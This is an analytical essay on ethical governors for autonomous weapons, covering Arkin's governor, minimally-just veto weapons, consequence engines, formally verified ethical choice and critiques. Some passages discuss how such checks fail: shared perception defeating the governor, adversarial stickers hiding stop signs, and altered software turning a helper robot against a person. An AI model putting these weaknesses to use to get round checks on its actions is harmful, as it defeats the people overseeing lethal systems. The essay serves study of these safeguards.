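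Arkin's group treated lethal force as a privileged kind of action. The drone can turn or climb as soon as the controller tells it to, but an attack must first pass through a "deliberate bottleneck", which the group added to force a "second opinion". This reason presupposes that another part of the drone proposes the attack. It explains why the drone should have a check, but not why the check should have no part in choosing targets.

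The governor's check is more useful when it relies on different evidence from the controller's. Suppose the controller wrongly proposes an attack in 5% of its encounters with civilians, and the governor misses 5% of those errors. If the two components' errors are independent, the robot wrongly attacks in 0.25% of those encounters. If the governor relies on the same wrong label as the controller, it misses every error and the figure stays at 5%. In Arkin's design, both components get the target's label from the same perceptual system, though intelligence from outside the robot should help.

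The group also described the governor as a "bolt-on component". An engineer can fit it between an existing robot's controller and its weapons without redesigning the rest, even on a purely reactive robot, which has no planning system. This is a good reason to build a filter, because a filter needs only the proposed command and the facts that the rules depend on, while a component that originated attacks would need information about the mission, the route and how the vehicle moves. However, a purely reactive robot keeps no map, so somebody would have to load one into the governor before it could apply a rule about hospitals outside the camera's view. The robot would also have no way to replan after the governor blocked a command.

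Arkin borrowed the maxim "first, do no harm" from medicine. His governor withholds force unless the rules call for it, so the robot's default is not to fire. The maxim works only if doing nothing is harmless, which isn't always true in war.

Programmers can also give a filter its rules a few at a time. Arkin told the robot-law researcher Yueh-Hsuan Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that his group never tried to encode all the laws of war. He wanted a robot to have only the rules that matter for a narrow mission, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. For clearing rooms, he gave two example rules, one against shooting civilians and one against shooting people who have surrendered. A governor with just these two rules would be of some use, although they would not protect a mosque with gunmen standing beside it. A robot that originated its own actions would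 need much more information before it could start, such as which door to enter and when to wait for the soldiers behind it.

Arkin wanted the robot to follow rules that people had already agreed on, not to derive new ones. He told Weng that he left machine learning out of the robot's missions for a related reason: he feared the robot would start to "generalize the targets in the field". It might learn, for example, that men who carried a certain kind of bag had often turned out to be fighters, and begin to attack everyone with that bag. Fixed rules prevent the governor from adding a class of target in this way. If a controller with learning software added one, the governor would depend on the perceptual system to label the man with the bag correctly.

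Finally, requiring an obligation ties each killing to a human order. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but mostly do not demand them. Writers for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI say that without such a requirement, programmers could make a weapon attack every lawful target it identifies, turning a permission into a standing instruction to use force. The writers consider this a significant argument against autonomous weapons in general.

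Arkin's rule answers part of their argument, because permission alone is never enough for his robot to fire. But the rule does not preserve a soldier's freedom to spare somebody. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer discusses soldiers who had a lawful target in their sights and chose not to shoot. One was George Orwell, who let an enemy soldier go during the Spanish Civil War because the man was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers. If a robot in Orwell's place had been ordered to engage enemy soldiers, its governor would have found an obligation to fire and no prohibition against it. Only the officer who wrote the order would have had any discretion, and only before anybody had seen the man.

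Arkin sometimes treats this kind of restraint as a weakness. Besides Marshall's figures on infantry, he cites a study which found that half the F-86 pilots in the Korean War never fired their guns, and he concludes that soldiers lacked an "offensive spirit". That figure doesn't show why the pilots didn't fire, and many may never have got close enough to an enemy aircraft. The conclusion also fits badly with "do no harm", because if a robot in doubt is right to hold its fire by default, some of the people who held theirs may have been right too.

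### Reasons that follow from the design

When Weng asked Arkin how the governor differs from ethical behavioural control, which builds the rules into the robot's behaviours, Arkin did not rank the two. His full architecture includes both, so he could use a governor and still try to improve the actions that the behaviours propose. In a robot with both, the governor would block unethical actions that behavioural control failed to prevent.

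The best reason that Arkin left unstated is that a filter's guarantee does not depend on the planner. Let π(*s*) be the response that planner π proposes in situation *s*, and let *M* again be the set of permissible responses. If the governor *G* works correctly, then:

*G*(π(*s*)) ∈ *M* for every planner π and every situation *s*

Engineers can replace the planner, or discover that it is badly flawed, without having to prove again that the governor works correctly. If a single component both chose and approved the attacks, they would have to re-examine it after every change. But if the new planner also supplies some of the governor's facts, such as the location of the target, the engineers have changed the governor's inputs and can no longer assume that the governor works correctly.

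A filter is also easier to inspect and test than a planner. A computer can try every combination of the assertions that the governor's rules use, but a planner that chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible plans, too many to test one by one.

Computer security engineers have long built checks of this kind, called reference monitors, which should be impossible to bypass, impossible to tamper with and small enough to test thoroughly. The governor meets these standards only in part. Its rule checker is small but relies on large perception software. Two-key permission protects the laws of war from tampering, but not the mission's rules. The drone can also call in artillery without going through the governor.

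The laws of war also suit a filter because most of them are prohibitions, and a robot can't choose what to attack from prohibitions alone. To originate attacks, it would need an aim, such as holding a bridge, and a way to judge which attacks would serve that aim. Arkin left the aim to the people who plan the mission.

### When is it safe to hold fire?

Holding fire is safest when only the robot is at risk. Suppose an unmanned scout vehicle is driving alone along an empty street when a man on a balcony raises a long tube to his shoulder. The tube could be a rocket launcher or a length of pipe, and a soldier in the street might have to shoot before he knew which. Arkin wrote that a commander can use robots "in a self-sacrificing manner", so this one can wait. The army loses a vehicle if the tube is a launcher, but waiting keeps the robot from killing a man who is only holding a pipe.

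A simple calculation, which is not Arkin's, shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the probability that the man is about to attack, *W* the cost of killing him if he is not, and *H* the cost of holding fire if he is. The expected cost of firing is (1 − *q*)*W*, and the expected cost of waiting is *qH*. Firing does less expected harm only if:

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *H*)

The wrongful death counts as 1. If losing the vehicle is a hundredth as bad, *H* is 0.01 and *q* has to exceed 0.99. If the man is aiming at a truck and three soldiers in it would die, *H* is 3 and *q* only has to exceed 0.25.

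The calculation shows that a threshold with almost no downside for a lone robot can be deadly for people who depend on the robot to protect them. It doesn't show that a commander should set the threshold at 0.25, because it treats all deaths alike, and Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

The prototype's landmark rule can make holding fire especially dangerous. Suppose a drone has orders to stop trucks carrying explosives, and it identifies one heading for a crowded mosque. If the truck is already close to the mosque when the controller proposes an attack, the governor has to refuse because the target is near a cultural landmark. The rule meant to protect the mosque then prevents the drone from saving the people inside, even though the law would allow the attack as long as the expected harm to civilians was not excessive.

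Two officers could override the governor, but perhaps not in time, because at 50 kilometres an hour the truck covers more than 800 metres in a minute. A prohibition on damaging landmarks would work better here than one on attacking near them. The governor could then search for a missile and release point that would destroy the truck and leave the mosque standing, as it searched for a way to spare the hospital in the convoy demonstration. It might not find one, since destroying the truck could set off the explosives.

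Withholding an attack doesn't always save the target. The governor notifies the operator when it blocks an attack, and the operator may then send a piloted aircraft or call in artillery, neither of which has a governor. If the governor blocks too many attacks, commanders may stop using the robot. The number of attacks a governor blocks is therefore a poor measure of how many lives it saves.

### Watt's governor works in both directions

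Arkin's group took the word "governor" from James Watt's device for steam engines, which they described as keeping the engine within safe bounds of performance. In Watt's device, the engine spins two weighted balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, perhaps because a mill has taken on more work, the balls drop and the valve opens. If ω is the engine's speed, ω₀ is the desired speed and *k* is a positive constant, the correction is roughly:

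change in valve opening = −*k*(ω − ω₀)

A steam engine's governor slows the engine when it runs too fast and speeds it up when it runs too slowly. Arkin's governor can stop an attack but never start one. The safety valve on the engine's boiler would be a closer comparison, because it opens when the pressure is too high and stays shut when the pressure is too low.

Watt's governor also responds to the speed the engine has reached, whereas Arkin's checks an attack before it happens. In Arkin's architecture, the ethical adaptor responds to results. It too only restricts the system, taking weapons away during a mission and not giving them back.

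Arkin later designed a governor that starts actions. Some patients with early Parkinson's disease lose movement in their facial muscles and can no longer communicate through expressions, which can harm their relationships with their caregivers. With Tufts University and support from the National Science Foundation, Arkin's group developed an "intervening ethical governor" for a robot that assists a patient and a caregiver. The robot intervenes if they begin to yell at each other or if one of them starts to leave the room. Its rules come from occupational therapy guides.

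This system is closer to Watt's governor because it tries to keep the caregiver's empathy within acceptable bounds and the patient's shame and embarrassment from rising too high. When Arkin spoke to Weng in February 2017, the group was testing it on people aged 50 or older and had not yet tried it with Parkinson's patients.

The later system shows that an ethical governor can originate actions as well as withhold them. The earlier governor was probably limited to withholding because a robot that starts an attack unnecessarily may kill somebody, whereas one that interrupts a conversation unnecessarily is only annoying. Arkin did not give this reason in the interview.

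### Weapons that can only refuse

Some researchers think Arkin's governor is designed to do too much. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, proposed "minimally-just" weapons, which people would aim and fire as they do now but which could abort a strike. Software in the weapon would check for anything on a short, hard-coded list of things it must not hit, such as the Red Cross symbol, protected sites and surrendering people. If one of these appeared unexpectedly in the target area, the weapon would override the order and follow a failsafe instruction.

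If *S* means that a person has ordered the strike, and *F*₁ to *F*ₖ are the items on the list, the test is:

Strike = *S* ∧ ¬(*F*₁ ∨ … ∨ *F*ₖ)

Arkin's governor withholds an attack unless its checks on discrimination, obligation and proportionality permit it. In a minimally-just weapon, a human order takes the place of those checks, and the weapon carries out the strike unless it detects a reason to stop.

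In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The charity had given the US military the hospital's coordinates, but the military's investigation found that the crew had mistaken the hospital for a building the Taliban held. A weapon that carried a list of hospital coordinates could have withheld fire without any moral reasoning.

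Galliott and Scholz argue first that the technology for minimally-just weapons already exists, whereas broader systems may need advances in AI that never come, and may not fit on a small, disposable weapon. Second, a short list leaves the machine less to interpret, so it has fewer chances to make a fatal error. They also think a short list keeps the moral decision closer to a person. They conclude that armies have a duty to build minimally-just weapons, while anything more ambitious may be good but is not required.

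They class Arkin's governor as the most advanced prototype of a "maximally-just" system, one that reasons about everything ethically permissible. They object that such reasoning, especially about proportionality and the rules of engagement, is prone to error when interests conflict. This is a strong objection to the collateral damage estimator. The estimator selected a bomb for the convoy without checking whether missiles would spare the people in the taxi, which a weapon without an estimator couldn't have done.

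The objection is weaker against the rest of the governor. Galliott and Scholz describe its logic as complex, but the prototype's rules are short combinations of true-or-false statements. They also say that maximally-just systems ensure that obligatory attacks take place. Arkin's governor can't do this, so in this respect his design is closer to theirs than they suggest.

The two designs would still treat some cases very differently:

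| Situation | Arkin's governor | Minimally-just weapon |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic that is on no map but has a red cross on its roof | Withholds if the perceptual system recognises the clinic and the attack would damage it | Refuses if it recognises the symbol |
| A taxi beside a convoy | Counts the people in the taxi as possible casualties | Strikes, because a taxi is not on the list |
| Enemy trucks on an empty road, with no obligation to attack them | Withholds | Strikes if a person orders it |
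| A hospital that the people who ordered the strike already know about | Withholds if the attack would damage the hospital | Strikes, because the hospital is not unexpected |

The result in the last row comes from how Galliott and Scholz handle deception. An enemy might paint a red cross on an ammunition store, which is illegal but would work against a weapon that always obeyed the symbol. Galliott and Scholz therefore have the weapon react only to protected objects that the strike's planners did not expect. Officers who know that the symbol is false can go ahead with the strike, but the same exception would let officers attack a real hospital on purpose. The weapon protects against mistakes but not crimes, although it would keep a log for investigators. Arkin's governor would refuse to attack the hospital unless two people overrode it.

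Galliott and Scholz add that false symbols may expose an enemy, because officers can check a suspicious site with the Red Cross. They also consider markings that fool image-recognition software. In one experiment, researchers altered stop signs so that a classifier misclassified every one as a speed-limit sign. A second group found that detectors, which first locate the sign in a wider scene, still recognised the altered signs. This reassured Galliott and Scholz, but in 2018 members of the first group used posters and stickers to hide stop signs from a detector.

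The best argument for the proposal is that if people order the same strikes as before, adding the software can only reduce the number that go ahead. A weapon that fails to detect a hidden red cross is no worse than one that never looks for it. The failsafe needs care, though, because a missile already in flight has to come down somewhere, and the people who live there may not be on the software's list of those to protect.

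Officers may also make more mistakes once they trust the software. Suppose they mistakenly aim 1% of strikes at protected sites and the weapon catches 80% of those errors, which leaves 0.2%. If the officers then check less carefully and their error rate rises to 5%, the weapon lets through 1%, which is no better than the original rate without the software. Galliott and Scholz warn that operators who rely on more complex systems may lose their skill at moral decisions, but this could also happen with their own simpler system.

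The list might not stay short either. Galliott and Scholz hope to prevent tragedies such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it. A passenger train carries no protected symbol, so the weapon would have to recognise ordinary civilian vehicles, and the taxi problem would then apply to it too. If it withheld every strike near a civilian vehicle, an enemy could protect a convoy by parking a bus beside it. If it withheld only those strikes that put too many civilians at risk, it would need a limit like the one in Arkin's table.

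Galliott and Scholz want the veto to become a recommended standard in the legal reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. They also want developers to share the code and training images openly, so that poorer countries can afford the software and researchers can look for its weaknesses.

Arkin had answered part of their objection a year earlier. He told Weng that nobody could yet capture all of human morality or all the laws of war, and that his robots should work only in high-intensity combat between states, not in counterinsurgency. Within those limits, he was not requiring the governor to reason about everything that is permissible.

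He could also answer that a minimally-just veto suits a weapon that a person has aimed, but not a drone that finds its own targets. If that veto had been the only restraint on the prototype's drone, the drone could have bombed any convoy clear of protected sites, regardless of how many taxis were parked beside it.

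## Designs that build the rules into the choice of action

Arkin's governor and the minimally-just weapon both apply their rules to an attack that someone or something else has already chosen. Other designs apply the rules earlier, while the robot is choosing what to do. Some of these only narrow the robot's options, while others select the action, so their rules can initiate an action as well as block one.

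### Constraining each behaviour

Arkin's own alternative is ethical behavioural control. In his final report to the Army, he recommended designing the behaviours with ethical constraints "from the onset", alongside the governor's "post facto suppression".

A behaviour maps a situation *s* to a response. Let β be the behaviour that attacks enemy vehicles. Without constraints, β proposes an attack whenever the robot has classified a vehicle as hostile. The constrained version, β′, applies the rules before it proposes anything, so that:

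β′(*s*) ∈ *M* for every situation *s*

*M* is again the set of permissible responses. If a convoy is on an empty road and an order requires an attack, β and β′ both propose one. If the convoy is beside a hospital, β still proposes an attack and the governor must stop it, whereas β′ proposes a nonlethal response, such as following the trucks until they move on. Behaviours that never use force, such as keeping to a route, need no changes.

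Arkin's group expected a deployed robot's controller to have such constraints. With them, the drone in the demonstration would have flown over the funeral without proposing an attack, so the governor would have had nothing to block.

The governor is still worth keeping because the controller combines the outputs of several behaviours, and two acceptable outputs can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose the attack behaviour picks a course that keeps the drone's bombs clear of a hospital, while another behaviour turns the drone to avoid a radio mast. The combined course may bring the release point closer to the hospital, although neither behaviour broke a rule. The governor could catch this because it tests the combined response, which Arkin and colleagues call the "overt" response. It would miss an error in facts that it shares with the behaviours, such as a map that omits a cemetery.

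Ethical behavioural control would also take more work than adding a governor, because engineers would have to rewrite and retest every lethal behaviour for each type of robot. Arkin's final report lists prototypes of the governor, the responsibility advisor and the ethical adaptor, with a video of each, but none of ethical behavioural control, so the group probably never built one.

The constrained behaviours would remove the options that the rules forbid and leave the rest of the decision to the planner. If the rules allowed the drone to attack either of two convoys, the planner would choose between them.

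### Simulating the outcomes first

In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England, and his co-authors Blum and Liu describe a robot they built that chooses its actions by predicting what each would lead to. It makes these predictions with a "consequence engine", a simulator that models the robot, its surroundings and anyone else moving nearby.

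In the team's example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot has four possible actions. The engine simulates each one and scores the result for both parties, with 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for falling into the hole:

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
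| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot then applies a rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous to the person. Here that is "ahead and right", so the robot bumps into the person to prevent the fall.

A veto could not produce this result. A governor with a rule against colliding with people would block "ahead and right", and the person would fall into the hole. To save the person, the robot has to break an ordinary safety rule, and it can determine that this is worthwhile only by comparing outcomes.

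The two kinds of design are more alike than this suggests. Writing for Robohub, a robotics website, Winfield described the consequence engine as a "governor" that tells the robot "what not to do". The robot's usual controller then picks from the remaining actions. In Robohub's *Ethical robots*, he argued that extending the engine from avoiding unsafe actions to minimising harm was surprisingly easy. But when the engine rules out every action except one, as in the table, it has in effect made the choice. It can also rule out standing still, whereas Arkin's governor always allows the robot to hold fire.

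### The rescue trials

The team tested the consequence engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled laboratory robots. Robot A had the engine. Robot H stood in for the person and could avoid obstacles but could not sense the hole. The hole was a virtual square 60 cm across in an arena of 220 by 180 cm.

Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, each for ten seconds into the future. That was the maximum, because the simulator ran at about 600 times real speed and so produced 300 seconds of simulation in each half second. It needed more computing power than an e-puck has, so it ran on a laptop, and a motion-tracking system supplied the robots' positions.

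With 30 moves to compare, the team replaced the hand-written table with a formula. The formula favoured moves that took robot A towards its goal and, if another robot was in danger, gave more weight to moves towards that robot.

When A was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. When H was heading for the hole, A drove into its path in every run and H turned away, although the team did not report how many runs there were. Then the team added a second endangered robot, H2, at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2*, gives the results of 33 runs:

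| Robots rescued | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

Winfield found the cause of the 14 failures by watching the videos. Robot A would start towards one robot, detect the danger to the other almost immediately, and turn round. He called this dithering. A lost so much time going back and forth that it could no longer reach either robot, although it had clearly had time to rescue one.

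Across the 33 runs, A rescued 22 of the 66 endangered robots. Its engine made a reasonable choice every half second, but if there was always time to rescue one robot, A would have rescued at least 33 by picking H or H2 at random and sticking to that choice.

The controller kept no record of which rescue it had begun. A simple remedy would be to make A continue a rescue unless the other robot's danger became greater by some margin. Winfield left out any rule for choosing between the two, partly because he thought ethicists should write it and partly because he wanted to test the robot on an evenly balanced dilemma. But a rule for sticking to a choice requires much less ethical theory than a rule for making one, and the engineers could have added it themselves.

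These results came from physical robots, which was unusual. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had put moral principles into one, and they classed Arkin's work as simulation. But the setting was very favourable. The team had programmed the arena into the simulator, so A could not have responded to a new hole. A was also faster, covering a metre in the time H took to cover 70 cm, and H drove straight ahead without trying to mislead it.

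A later experiment from Winfield's line of work exposed another risk. One small humanoid robot stood in for a person who had to pick the correct button out of two, and a second robot had software that predicted outcomes so that it could help. With small changes to that software, the researchers made the second robot compete with the first or act against it. A robot that can work out which action helps a person most can also find the most harmful one. A sabotaged governor is also dangerous, because it lets through whatever the planner proposes, but it can't search for a worse attack.

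### Proving that the robot makes the best choice it knows of

Trials with physical robots can test only some of the situations that might arise. Louise Dennis, a computer scientist then at the University of Liverpool, and her colleagues tried to prove that a robot chooses correctly in every case their model allows. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), the robot's software chooses among whole plans using an ethical policy written by people. The policy ranks principles by how serious it is to violate them. A simple policy might rank killing as worse than stealing, and stealing as worse than lying. One plan counts as worse than another if it violates a more serious principle that the other respects.

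One of the systems whose code *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) makes available is an unmanned aircraft that is low on fuel. Suppose such an aircraft can reach three landing places. The places here are invented, and the columns run from the gravest principle to the least grave:

| Landing place | Endangers people | Damages property | Breaks a flying rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A busy road | Yes | No | No |
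| A field with a greenhouse | No | Yes | Yes |
| A closed airfield | No | No | Yes |

The aircraft should choose the airfield. If the airfield is out of range, it should choose the field over the road. Although the field violates two principles and the road only one, landing on the road endangers people, which outranks any number of lesser violations. This ranking avoids having to decide how many greenhouses are worth one life. It is also rigid, since a tiny risk to one person would outweigh the certain destruction of a whole village's crops.

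The proof establishes that the software always executes the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". If *p* ≺ *q* means that plan *p* is worse than plan *q* according to those beliefs, the property is:

execute(*p*) → there is no available plan *q* with *p* ≺ *q*

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes an earlier prototype by the same researchers that controlled a simulated unmanned aircraft. They verified that it behaved unethically only when it had no option that was more ethical.

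Both guarantees depend on the software's beliefs and plans. If the aircraft's camera misses the traffic, the software treats the busy road as empty and lands the aircraft on it. The proof still holds, because the software chose the best plan according to its beliefs.

### The consequence engine on a grid

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied the method to the rescue scenario using model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of another program and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. Model checking requires a finite number of situations, but a physical arena has infinitely many, so they rewrote the engine and replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid of squares with a hole in the centre.

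The robot can move to any square in one step. At each step, each of two simulated people has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The engine considers the parties in a fixed order of priority. For party *h*, it adds up the severity of the predicted outcomes of each action *a*, which gives a total *Sₕ*(*a*), and keeps only the actions with the lowest total:

keep(*h*, *A*) = {*a* ∈ *A* : *Sₕ*(*a*) ≤ *Sₕ*(*a*′) for every *a*′ ∈ *A*}

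It then repeats this for the next party, using only the remaining actions. Finally, the robot picks the one that brings it closest to its goal.

In Winfield's table of four actions, the order of priority decides whether the robot saves the person. If people come first, the totals are 10, 10, 4 and 10, which leaves only "ahead and right", and the robot saves the person. If the robot comes first, the totals are 0, 10, 4 and 0, which leaves "ahead and left" and "stand still", and the person falls into the hole under both.

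Adding up the scores can also lead to a bad choice. With the 2014 scores, three people in low-speed collisions total 12 and one person in the hole scores 10, so an engine using those scores would let one person fall to avoid bumping into three. This could not happen in the grid because it had only two people.

The researchers proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because it was not true. Sometimes the hole lay between the robot and a person, and the robot could not get past it in time. They did prove two narrower properties:

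- If the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, that person never falls into the hole.
- If the engine selects an action after which a person falls, a person would have fallen under every other action too.

A second program, which calculates probabilities, showed that the first person never fell into the hole but the second sometimes did. The researchers traced this to the robot's first move, which was always to the same far corner because that was the safe square closest to its goal. From there, the hole blocked its way to the second person.

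Nobody was in danger when the robot made that move, so the ethical rule did not apply, yet the move determined whom the robot could save later. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019), writing about automated planning, similarly doubt that it always makes sense to judge each decision in a plan separately. An armed drone could have the same problem. If it flies to one end of its search area to save fuel, it may arrive over a convoy from the only direction that puts a hospital in the line of fire.

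The proof also did not reveal the dithering. On the grid, the robot crosses any distance in one step, so it loses no time by changing direction. The e-pucks lost several seconds when they did so, enough to make them fail in 14 of 33 runs. A proof about a simplified model can rule out errors in the logic, but the researchers needed physical robots to find an error that depended on time.

### Constraints in the mission orders

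Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School put the rules into the robot's orders, using human crews as their model. A captain gives the sailor at the wheel an order such as "left rudder 30 degrees" as part of a mission that has limits, and doesn't expect the sailor to reason about the laws of war. The researchers divided the robot's software in the same way. The lowest level controls the vehicle, the middle level carries out tasks such as searching an area, and the top level selects the next task. Most of the ethical constraints belong in the top level.

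The orders take the form of a flowchart. Each task ends in success, failure or a breach of a constraint, and the chart states what the robot does next in each case. A mission might run as follows:

1. Search the area for a hostile boat. If there is none, return to base.
2. Identify the boat. If the identification fails, follow it and report.
3. Ask a commander for permission to attack. If the commander refuses or does not reply, return to base.
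4. Attack, then report the result.

People can trace every route through such a chart before the robot leaves. With five tasks, three results for each and no loops, there are at most 3⁵ = 243 routes, and a computer can quickly check that none of them reaches "attack" without passing through "ask for permission". Software can also search the orders for contradictions, so an officer could learn before launch that an order to attack convoys might conflict with the protection of hospitals. Arkin's governor detects such a conflict only during the mission, once the convoy has parked near a hospital.

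This design gives up flexibility, because the robot can do only what the chart lists. The check covers the sequence of tasks but not whether the robot's reports are true. If the robot mistakenly identifies a fishing boat as hostile and the commander trusts the report, the mission proceeds against the wrong target while still following an approved sequence.

### A governor that starts actions

The "intervening" governor that Jaeeun Shim and Arkin developed for patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers uses obligations differently from the armed version. An obligation in the drone only lets through an attack that the controller has proposed, whereas one in the care robot makes the robot act. When a caregiver begins to yell, this meets a rule's conditions and the robot interrupts, even though no other component has suggested it. Arkin said in the Robohub interview with Weng that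 he had always meant the architecture to be general.

A robot that starts actions can intervene needlessly, such as by interrupting a couple who always talk loudly, or miss real harm, such as a caregiver humiliating a patient in a quiet voice. Making the robot more sensitive to raised voices helps it catch more arguments, but it also causes more needless interruptions and does not help the robot detect quiet cruelty.

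The group's 2017 test, on older people without Parkinson's disease, can show how such people react to the interruptions. Finding out whether the robot protects a patient's dignity over months of care would require a study with patients and their caregivers.

The five designs move the rules to different places, and each brings a failure that a plain veto doesn't have:

| Design | What it generates | What it blocks | What researchers checked | New failure |
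|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical behavioural control | Proposals that already satisfy the rules | Forbidden attacks, before anything proposes them | Probably nothing, because the group seems never to have built it | Acceptable outputs combine into an unacceptable one |
| Winfield's consequence engine | The action with the least predicted danger to people | Actions with worse predictions | Rescues by laboratory robots | The robot switches between two rescues and completes neither |
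| Dennis's ranked plans | The plan with the least grave violations | Plans that the software believes are worse | The choice itself, by proof on a computer model | A false belief leads to a harmful plan that passes the proof |
| Mission constraints | The tasks in the orders | Tasks that breach a limit | Routes through the orders, before launch | The robot meets an event that the orders do not cover |
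| The intervening governor | Interruptions | Hostile exchanges, if people respond to the interruption | Reactions of older people without Parkinson's disease | The robot interrupts a harmless conversation |

### Work since 2025

Recent research has mostly extended the formal approaches. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) models ethical decisions with fuzzy Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between states according to fixed rules, and "fuzzy" means that a statement can be partly true. A robot using this model could retain a risk value of 0.6, whereas Arkin's governor reduces every level of certainty to either the label "discriminated" or no label.

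The paper's title also distinguishes verification, which checks that a program follows its rules, from validation, which checks that they are the right rules. The fuzzy-net paper cites an "ethical Turing test" as one way to validate a machine. The test compares the machine's answer to a dilemma with the choice an ethicist would make. Most of the proofs by Dennis's group concern verification, so they would work equally well for a policy that ranked property above people.

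*Formal Raising* (2026) proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, not only to the finished product. The proposed method uses an adjustable order of priorities to settle conflicts between rules and explains how it settled them. Ongoing verification would suit a system that changes as it learns, because a proof about one version may not hold for the next.

*Formal Raising* also describes two related projects. Priya and Rao use a logic that covers behaviour over time, and they evaluate it on loan predictions and on COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Ghosh and Smith combine the logic of duties with formal verification. Their method allows for changing surroundings and several agents, and they demonstrate it on an unmanned aircraft.

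Temporal logic would be useful in a weapon because it can express rules about a whole mission, such as "stop after ten expected civilian deaths." The published search in Arkin's governor could not apply this rule because it keeps no running total of expected deaths. Even with temporal logic, the drone would still need a sound estimate of the deaths from each attack.

### What would happen in combat?

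None of this work establishes how a robot that chooses actions on ethical grounds would perform in combat. The evidence consists of proofs about computer models, a few dozen runs with small robots and a study of conversations. A drone would have to predict what armed people, some of them trying to deceive it, will do over minutes or hours, whereas the e-pucks had to predict ten seconds of straight-line driving.

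Better predictions would only partly remove another difficulty. The following example is not from any of these researchers, whose robots were unarmed. Suppose a drone uses a consequence engine to minimise deaths. If the engine counts only the deaths the drone causes, the drone never fires, because holding fire always scores best. To be of any military use, the engine must also count the deaths the drone could prevent.

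Now suppose that a truck with two people in it is approaching a crowded market, and that the drone estimates a probability *p* that the truck carries a bomb. An explosion would kill 100 people, including the two in the truck. Destroying the truck early would kill only those two. The expected number of deaths is 100*p* if the drone waits and 2 if it attacks, so it attacks whenever:

*p* > 0.02

The drone would destroy the truck even if there were a 97% chance that the people in it were delivering vegetables. No one has ordered the attack, and the law requires attackers to treat people as civilians in case of doubt. Even if the consequence engine's arithmetic were correct, Arkin's governor would withhold the attack because the drone had not identified the truck as a military target with enough certainty. To make the engine comply with the same law, an engineer would have to apply that threshold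 before the engine compared outcomes, which amounts to putting a governor in front of it.

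## Does the governor leave the planner's judgment unexamined?

A governor can block an unlawful attack without using information about how the planner selected it. Because it doesn't use that information, it can also permit an attack that satisfies its rules but has a badly chosen target.

### Who makes the charge

Nobody seems to have published this charge against Arkin's governor in exactly that form, but its premises come from critics who were mostly arguing about something else.

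Andreas Matthias, the philosopher who described the responsibility gap, comes closest. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he calls the governor metaphor "dangerously misleading", partly because it hides a clash of interests. A steam engine's governor serves the owner, who wants the engine to run at a safe speed. An army wants to win, and an ethical governor will sometimes get in its way. He also objects that the metaphor reduces morality to correcting deviations from a "reference ethical action", which leaves no room for conscience or dissent. This objection fits Arkin's choice of the word "governor" better than it fits his program, which has no such corrective loop.

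In a German magazine interview, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Reisener and Lehr (2012) asked Matthias about Arkin's reported successes. He replied that the military writes the rules of engagement for its own wars, keeps the robot's code secret and lets no outsider check that the code follows the rules. He wanted independent third parties to build the moral software. An army that supplies both the planner and the governor can make the same convenient assumption in each.

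Matthias also argued that rules of engagement contradict each other. Arkin's book quotes one rule from the Kosovo conflict that protects civilian objects and another that makes enemy aircraft over enemy territory legitimate targets. Matthias thought the second would cover airliners. The governor can resolve this contradiction because a prohibition always overrides an order to attack. It would spare the airliner as long as the perceptual system recognised it as one, but the crew of the USS Vincennes failed to recognise an airliner.

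In *The Strategic Robot Problem*, Heather Roff (2014) argues that the debate over whether robots can spare civilians has neglected how armed forces generate military objectives and target lists. She considers making those lists inherently strategic, and thinks a machine that took over the task would undermine existing command structures and leave people with little to do.

Ryan Tonkens's *The case against robotic warfare* (2012) responds directly to Arkin, but it mainly disputes whether the prospect of robots that behave better than soldiers is a good reason to build them. It bears more on Arkin's hypothesis than on how the governor filters proposals.

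Put together, the premises give this argument:

1. The planner decides what to attack, when, and in what order.
2. The governor receives the proposed attack and some facts about it, but not the planner's reasons.
3. A check that doesn't receive the reasons can catch a bad one only if it leads to a proposal that breaks a rule.
4. Bad reasons that lead to rule-abiding proposals therefore go through.

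The argument is valid, and it applies to almost any filter. The important question is how much harm can get through this way, which depends on whether the governor has evidence of its own, whether anything compares one target with another, whether harm builds up over several attacks, and what the planner leaves out of its proposals.

### Does the governor have evidence of its own?

The governor can't independently check what the target is, because it gets the target's label from the same perceptual system as the controller.

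Even a modest amount of sharing does a lot of damage. Let *e* be the rate at which the controller wrongly proposes attacks on civilians, and *c* the share of those errors that come from perception the two components share. Suppose the governor misses all of the shared errors and a fraction *m* of the others. The rate of wrongful attacks is then:

*e* × [*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*]

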